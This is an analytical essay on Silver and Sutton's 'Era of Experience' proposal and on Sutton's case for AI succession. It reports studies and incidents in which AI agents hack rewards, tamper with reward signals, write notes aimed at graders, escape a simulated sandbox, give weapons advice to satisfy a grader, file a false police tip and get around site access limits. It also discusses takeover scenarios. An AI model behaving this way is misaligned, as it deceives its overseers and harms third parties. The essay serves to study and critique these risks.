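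The last setting is a simple grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01, so a second box raises the total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent with a short horizon pushed in only one, as intended, provided the overseer's approval was accurate enough to guide it. In this toy setting, a longer horizon led the agent to tamper with its reward, as expected from the horizon argument.

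Farquhar and colleagues then reran the loan experiment with an outcome in place of the overseer's opinion. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and they used that decision as approval for the rewritten application. The LLM again revealed the applicant's nationality through its tone. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and not on its real consequences, which is the opposite of what Silver and Sutton advise.

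Farquhar and colleagues accept that discovering AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible with MONA, because the overseer would have to see the move's merit in advance. They developed the method for much more capable agents, whose plans people could no longer check reliably. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

MONA also can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattery, so it would not have fixed the GPT-4o update. A grounded reward may do better against flattery. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce it by showing raters the simulated outcome of an AI's advice before they judge it. An agent that both talks to its user and makes long plans would need protection from both kinds of trick, but the two remedies conflict because MONA keeps later outcomes out of the reward and a grounded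 reward depends on them.

### Reward hacking in production training

Farquhar and colleagues designed their settings to invite cheating, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found many cases of cheating in training tasks that it meant to be sound. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including reward hacking and tasks that didn't work.

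Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own hackable tasks to study their effect on it. It then ran the model through simulated security tests, in which another LLM generated the result of each action. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to outside companies. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and would give advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training behaved better in the security simulations, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

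The 80 tasks gave the model much more hackable training than a normal model gets. Anthropic's researchers also found that the model behaved well when no clear grader was present, and they saw no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task or tried to preserve itself. So the experiment supports Byrnes's claim about gaming, but not his account of an agent that waits a long time for an opportunity. The good behaviour without a grader is only partly reassuring, because it makes a model that games its graders hard to spot.

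The result also counts against Turner's prediction that ordinary RL would not produce reward-seeking spontaneously. Anthropic found that the model was strongly motivated to get high scores without being told to seek them. Turner could reply that an LLM already has a concept of a grader, which he has accepted makes reward-seeking more likely, and that the developers chose the tasks because they were hackable. OpenAI has found that several frontier models, at intermediate stages of training, reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. This is also evidence against his prediction, although a model can reason about a grader without being motivated to get its approval.

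Anthropic's main remedy is to find and repair bad tasks. It also found that adding training meant to teach good conduct can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting, which means explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, for example by telling the model to hard-code a solution so that the tests pass. The model then learns less of the bad habit and still learns most of the useful skill. They showed this in four settings, but in all four they trained the model on examples of bad behaviour rather than by RL.

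These remedies bear on the suggestion by Byrnes's commenters that developers would have to solve gaming before they could build very capable agents. Anthropic did spend heavily on the problem, as the commenters would expect, but it kept producing more capable models without solving it. By spring 2026 it was making training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. That summer it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It suspects that flawed training tasks contributed, but does not think they were the only cause. In September Anthropic added that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

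### What agents learn from their own experience

An agent can also learn from experience without further training of its LLM, by keeping notes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study such agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, which cites Silver and Sutton's essay in its opening sentence. After each task, the agent stores a short record of what worked. For each new task, it looks up the three most relevant records and adds them to its instructions.

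Zhao and colleagues let agents built on seven LLMs collect records from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. Every agent became less safe. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that three of the agents carried out in a web browsing test and a household task test.

| LLM | Web, before | Web, after | Household, before | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
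| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 24.5 | 36.4 |

In a second experiment, whose agents kept adding records as they worked, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web tasks with its records and 38% with neutral text of the same length, so longer instructions were not the cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the records' content, which covers how to get things done but never when to stop. When they added records of the agent refusing harmful tasks, it became safer but completed fewer of the harmless ones.

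These agents differ from Silver and Sutton's because no reward adjusts the model itself, but the same problem could occur in both. An agent that has been given only harmless tasks has learned that carrying out a task works, and it has no experience from which to learn which tasks would hurt someone.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested agents in small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. After each step, the agent received a single bit indicating whether that step had been dangerous, but not why. After every three attempts, an LLM reviewed what had happened and rewrote the agent's rules in plain English.

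In one grid, a box blocks the shortest path to the goal. Pushing it straight down earns a visible reward of 45 but traps the box permanently in a corner, and the hidden score is only 35. Pushing it sideways takes longer, and both the visible reward and the hidden score are 43. The agents learned to push it sideways, and one wrote that it was dangerous to enter the box's square from the north. Across five such worlds, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically finished with no danger warnings, and they needed only one or two rounds of review to find the safe behaviour.

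This is the best experimental support here for Silver and Sutton's claim that an agent could notice human concern and change its behavior. The agent needed very little feedback, and people could read the rules it wrote. But Gallego's signal flagged every danger immediately, and the agent could not influence it. When Gallego made half of all safe steps trigger false alarms, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in a world where the agent has to behave the same whether or not a supervisor is present.

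Gallego also argues that an agent needs a danger signal separate from its reward, because agents that reviewed only their reward became less safe. His evidence is mixed. In a boat-racing world, Claude's typical hidden score fell from 20 to −10 when it reviewed reward alone, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, which looks more like a failed search for reward than a successful hack. In another world, reward alone was enough to teach the safe route. His argument still matters for the essay's scheme, which combines everything into one number, so a large enough gain in fitness or profit could outweigh a sign of distress.

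### How late feedback can arrive

In Gallego's worlds the warning came at the next step, but a deployed system's mistake can go unnoticed for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the submission.

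The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and describes most of them as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

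This incident shows how Silver and Sutton's scheme could miss a harm, although it was not a trial of the scheme, because nobody was training the model on feedback from the police. The people affected were not the model's users, and they couldn't complain about a mistake they didn't know about. The spam filter that protected them also hid it. Anthropic eventually found the tip and says it is changing its training, so trial and error worked here, but slowly and on an error that did no lasting damage.

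### The brake of slow experiments

Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experiments take will slow AI self-improvement. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a partial test of this, since much of the work of improving an AI is writing and running software. Anthropic's training tasks needed no laboratory, and the company produced them faster than human reviewers could check them. Its decision to stop and repair the tasks held training back in April, but a competitor could have decided otherwise.

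When the physical world slows things down, it can also do harm by delaying correction. An agent can practise at the speed of a computer, but a bad treatment or a false accusation may take months to be discovered, and the reward stays the same until then. An agent that updated its behaviour once an hour would make 1,944 updates in the 81 days that the Philadelphia police took to hear about their false tip.

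## Sutton's argument that humans should accept succession to AI

Sutton and Silver's safety scheme works only while people can correct their agents. Sutton has also argued, on his own, that people will eventually lose power to AI and should welcome this. According to Byrnes, Silver endorses the statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

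Sutton laid out his argument in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. He uses *succession* to mean the passing of resources and power from present humans to AI or AI-augmented humans.

### Is succession inevitable?

The argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
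2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is "sort of inevitable". Patel told him he agreed with all four points and the conclusion. Sutton had listed the same points in a speech two weeks earlier, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

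Sutton's conclusion would be true if machines took over and people died out, but also if people added AI to their own minds and stayed in charge. This makes it easier to defend but less informative, since most people care a great deal which of these happens. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley who want "posthumans" to replace our species reject replacement by separate machines, because they hope to become the posthumans themselves. Sutton's argument doesn't distinguish these people from those who would accept replacement by separate machines. He also told Patel that some of the possible outcomes are bad, so even he doesn't treat "inevitable" as meaning "good".

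The second step, that people will figure out intelligence, is stronger than the argument needs. Developers can build a system without understanding how it works, as they already do with LLMs, so superintelligence might arrive before that happens.

The first step is weaker than it has to be, because it describes the present and the conclusion is about the whole future. Sutton could say that without a world authority there is always some chance that somebody builds superintelligence. If that chance is 10% in every decade, the chance that nobody has built it after 500 years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, which is close enough to inevitable. But suppose people get better at preventing it, and the chance halves each decade, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The chance that nobody ever builds it is then

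(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 0.81

These numbers are invented, but the example shows that Sutton needs a further premise, that coordination will never improve fast enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes this premise. He agrees with Sutton that people should choose deliberately among possible futures, but he does not accept that humans will always be unable to coordinate, or that AI dominance is the only option. Countries have sometimes coordinated without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Coordinating on superintelligence would be much harder, because those chemicals had substitutes and a country that cheated gained little. Mowshowitz has shown that the first step of Sutton's argument is incomplete, but not that people will succeed in coordinating.

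People's beliefs about the gap may also affect its size. For example, a government that expects every agreement to fail has little reason to negotiate one. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes lecturer James O'Sullivan, who argues that once people accept human-level AI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

The fourth step fits the history of humans and other animals fairly well, but it fits the history of power among humans rather badly, since wealth, numbers, law and weapons have usually mattered more than intelligence in deciding who rules. Sutton could reply that a superintelligence would be as much more intelligent than us as we are than other animals. Even so, it would gain power only if it sought power or people gave it power, and it might gain a lot of power without gaining all of it.

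Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, raised a related doubt when he debated Sutton in Toronto in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that he thought people who fear AI tend to equate intelligence with dominance, and that he said there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. The historical claim seems wrong, because humans have wiped out many species, mostly by hunting them or taking their land without any wish to destroy them. If Sutton is right that intelligence need not bring dominance, his fourth step needs more support than he gives it.

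### Why he welcomes it

Someone could accept all four steps and still dread the result. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee says he would prefer a different outcome but sees no other option. Sutton makes much the same prediction but thinks people should be proud of the outcome, so he needs separate reasons for that pride.

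One of Sutton's arguments for accepting succession is that humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. Another draws on the history of the universe, which he divides into four stages in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Plants, animals and people are *replicators*, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have intelligent children. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways, and designed AIs could design other AIs.

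This picture does not show that a later stage is better than an earlier one. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore complains that people who hold such views treat humanity as expendable yet give it a vital part in the story of the cosmos, without explaining why the story matters. The contrast between replication and design is also less sharp for the agents Sutton wants to build. Their designers would write the learning method, but the agents would get most of their knowledge from experience, and he and Silver concede in their essay that such systems may be harder to interpret. Patel similarly described AIs as "entities we don't fully understand".

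Sutton also thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. He finds this puzzling, because people hold these attitudes so strongly that they hardly feel like choices. Patel replied that people could regard AIs as kin and still worry about giving them power, just as they would worry about handing power to the next generation of humans if they expected it to be Nazis.

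Sutton answered that most people have little influence over what happens anyway, and gave control of atom bombs as an example. But people who can't influence who controls the bombs still have good reason to care who does. Sutton then said that people's attitude to change depends on how good they think the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad", and that humanity's record is far from perfect, though perhaps the best there has been.

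Patel replied with the example of the Russian Revolution. He argued that a Russian in the 1900s might have been right that the tsar was ruling badly, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before supporting them. Sutton conceded that people should try to make the future good, but said they should avoid feeling entitled to it just because they were here first. He asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have. He said it would be "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because other people want something different and this leads to conflict. He would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families.

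The argument for modesty about steering the future has some merit, since many people with grand plans for humanity have done great harm. But a company that builds superintelligence also decides the future for people who would have chosen otherwise, so the same modesty would count against building it.

Patel then suggested a more modest kind of control. He said good parents don't plan for their son to become president, but they try to give him values that would make him behave decently if he did. Patel thought people could do the same for AI. Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel didn't think so, but he pointed out that parents teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm without first settling what true morality is. Sutton accepted that teaching general principles could make a good future more likely, though he still expected the children to come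 up with strange values.

Patel has the stronger argument in this exchange. Developers do not need universal agreement to prefer an honest AI to a dishonest one. They also cannot train an RL agent without a reward function, and any reward function will favour some kinds of behaviour whether or not everyone approves.

### Can something inevitable be voluntary?

Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that if things change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. This condition seems to conflict with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people who can't prevent something haven't really agreed to it.

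Succession could be both voluntary and inevitable if people chose each small step freely but the overall result was inevitable. A firm might hire an AI manager because it does the job better, and a person might accept a brain implant because it helps them work. Nobody would force these choices, but over the years they would move power to AI and to augmented people.

But by Sutton's fourth step, people who declined augmentation would still lose most of their influence through competition. Suppose two firms start out the same size. The one run by AI grows by 10% a year, and the one run by humans grows by 2%. After 30 years the first is almost ten times the size of the second, whose share of their combined size has fallen from 50% to about 9%. The second firm's owners have lost most of their influence without ever agreeing to give it up.

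The condition would mean more than this only if someone guaranteed people who opt out a secure income, some land or a vote that counts. Sutton doesn't say who would do so. He distrusts central authorities, and the first step of his argument is that people do not agree on how to run the world. Many countries could each protect the right to refuse, but they would then need to keep enough power to enforce it, which would limit succession.

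### From "successors" to a more exciting world

Sutton held much the same view before the Patel interview. According to Rifat, he questioned in Toronto in 2023 why AI's goals should always match human ones, and said it was arrogant to assume that human goals are the best. He thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves and suggested that some might be more like citizens than tools. He expected that AIs could live peacefully alongside humans, as people with different goals mostly do with one another. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He also said that humans should not resist the rise of AIs, which might become our "successors". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a starker statement by Sutton, that AIs may "displace us from existence".

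In 2025 Sutton combined this view with his technical work. Amii lists his Edmonton talk as "The Era of Experience & The Age of Design", and "the Age of Design" is his name for the fourth stage of the universe. NUS News reports in *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) that in Singapore that June he called AI the "inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and predicted that it would be an "unalloyed good". That prediction is hard to reconcile with the bad outcomes he acknowledged to Patel three months later.

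In Shanghai, Sutton said that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. Some may, but AI companies can benefit from public confidence, and neither motive is evidence of how large the danger is. In another talk, he asked whether the threat comes from AIs or from us, since we worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replied that the "Era of Experience" essay is full of reasoning about AIs that don't exist yet, and that Sutton readily predicts their abilities.

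Sutton denies that he is "arguing in favor of human extinction", but his answers in a later interview complicate the denial. David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, for a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought "it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He also asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

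Sutton's acceptance of extinction depends on a large "if" and is different from wanting it, but it is still much more than a prediction. His comparison with a child leaves out the years parents spend shaping a child's character, and the courts and prisons that restrain adults who do serious harm. A child also inherits human social instincts, which an RL agent, on Byrnes's account, would lack by default.

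By 2026 Sutton's tone was milder. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their company, Oak Lab, an investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if the company succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said, and he predicted that the world would become even more exciting and interesting for humans. He may have changed his mind, or he may have adapted his answer for an investor. His answer is also consistent with everything he had said before, because people could find the world exciting without having any power in it.

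### A choice between two extremes

Byrnes thinks Sutton goes wrong by imagining only two options: either humanity builds superintelligence as fast as possible, which may well lead to extinction, or an eternal global dictatorship prevents anyone from ever building it. Byrnes calls this "an outrageously false dichotomy", because developers could also try to make a superintelligence that wants to treat people well. He uses this dichotomy to explain how Sutton can hope for a future in which extinction is likely and still deny arguing for extinction. On this reading, Sutton thinks extinction would be bad but the dictatorship would be worse. Byrnes therefore considers Sutton badly mistaken but doesn't think he wants everyone dead.

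Other statements by Sutton support Byrnes's reading, though he has never set out the choice in quite these terms and acknowledged in the Patel interview that people should try for a good outcome. NUS News reports that he said in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and warned that central authorities abuse their power or slow everything down. An abstract for his talk *The future of AI* makes the same contrast, between "centralized control based on fear/safety" and decentralised cooperation.

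Sutton's worry about central control is reasonable for regulation, since a body with the power to stop dangerous AI could misuse that power. It does not apply to most alignment research, because a company can test its own reward function and publish the results without a central authority's approval. Sutton co-founded a research institute, Openmind, that plans to give away all its work so that no country can control it. Safety researchers could release their work the same way.

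### What succession would mean for alignment work

If power is certain to pass to AI, it may seem pointless to work on what AI will value. The opposite is closer to the truth. Let s be the probability of succession, Δ the amount by which alignment work raises the chance that it goes well, and D the difference in value between its going well and going badly. The expected benefit of the work, if it matters only when succession happens, is

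s × Δ × D

This is largest when s is 1, so someone as confident of succession as Sutton should value the work more than someone who expects humans to keep control. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to argue that the work won't help or that the outcomes hardly differ. He can't argue the second, because he told Patel that the outcomes range from good to bad.

Sutton needs some standard of value to tell a good successor from a bad one, even though he doubts that people can agree on such a standard. He would still need one if he said that humans are just one species and that only the universe as a whole matters. An AI that turned every planet into paperclips would be a successor, but presumably not one that made the universe the best it could be.

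According to NUS News's report of the Singapore lecture, Sutton's own proposal is to leave AIs as they are and change the world around them. People raised where cooperation is irrational do not cooperate, so he wants a world in which AIs see cooperation as natural.

This could work while humans and AIs need each other, but the fourth step of his argument implies that the need will fade. Suppose an AI gains T by trading with people. It could instead take what they have, which is worth R, at a cost c if they resist. Suppose also that it places a value w on their welfare for its own sake. It will cooperate if

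T + w ≥ R − c

As AIs gain power, c falls because people can no longer resist effectively, and T falls because AIs can do for themselves whatever people used to offer. If R is large, eventually only w can keep the inequality true. Sutton's proposal addresses T and c, while alignment research addresses w.

Byrnes makes the same point with the European conquest of the Americas. Trade with Native Americans would have benefited the Europeans, but killing or enslaving them and taking their land benefited the Europeans more. By contrast, working adults could band together to rob their retired parents, but they do not, because they like having their parents around.

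Sutton might answer that there will be many AIs, as he told Sequoia Capital, and that they will need rules to live with one another. If those rules protect property in general, breaking them to rob humans might be risky for any AI. This is probably the best defence of his proposal, but rules that hold among the powerful do not always extend to everyone else. Europeans had elaborate property law among themselves and still broke their treaties with Native Americans.

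In the Patel interview, Sutton described a problem of this kind inside a single AI. He imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn about distant places and then absorbs what they bring back. He warned that the new material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and could warp or destroy the mind that took it in. Such an AI would want a reliable way to learn another mind's real goals, and people want one now for the same reason.

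Developers would also have to treat the AIs in his two lines of work differently. The agents he describes with Silver pursue their users' goals, and the users can adjust their rewards, whereas the AIs he defended in Toronto would have their own goals and some claim to be left alone. He could say that the fitness assistant is a tool, like the self-driving car, and that only more advanced AIs deserve to be treated as citizens. But he expects the same kind of learning from experience to produce both, and he has not said how developers would know when to stop correcting an agent. They could not rely on the agent's own answer, because the training that shaped its goals would also have shaped that answer.
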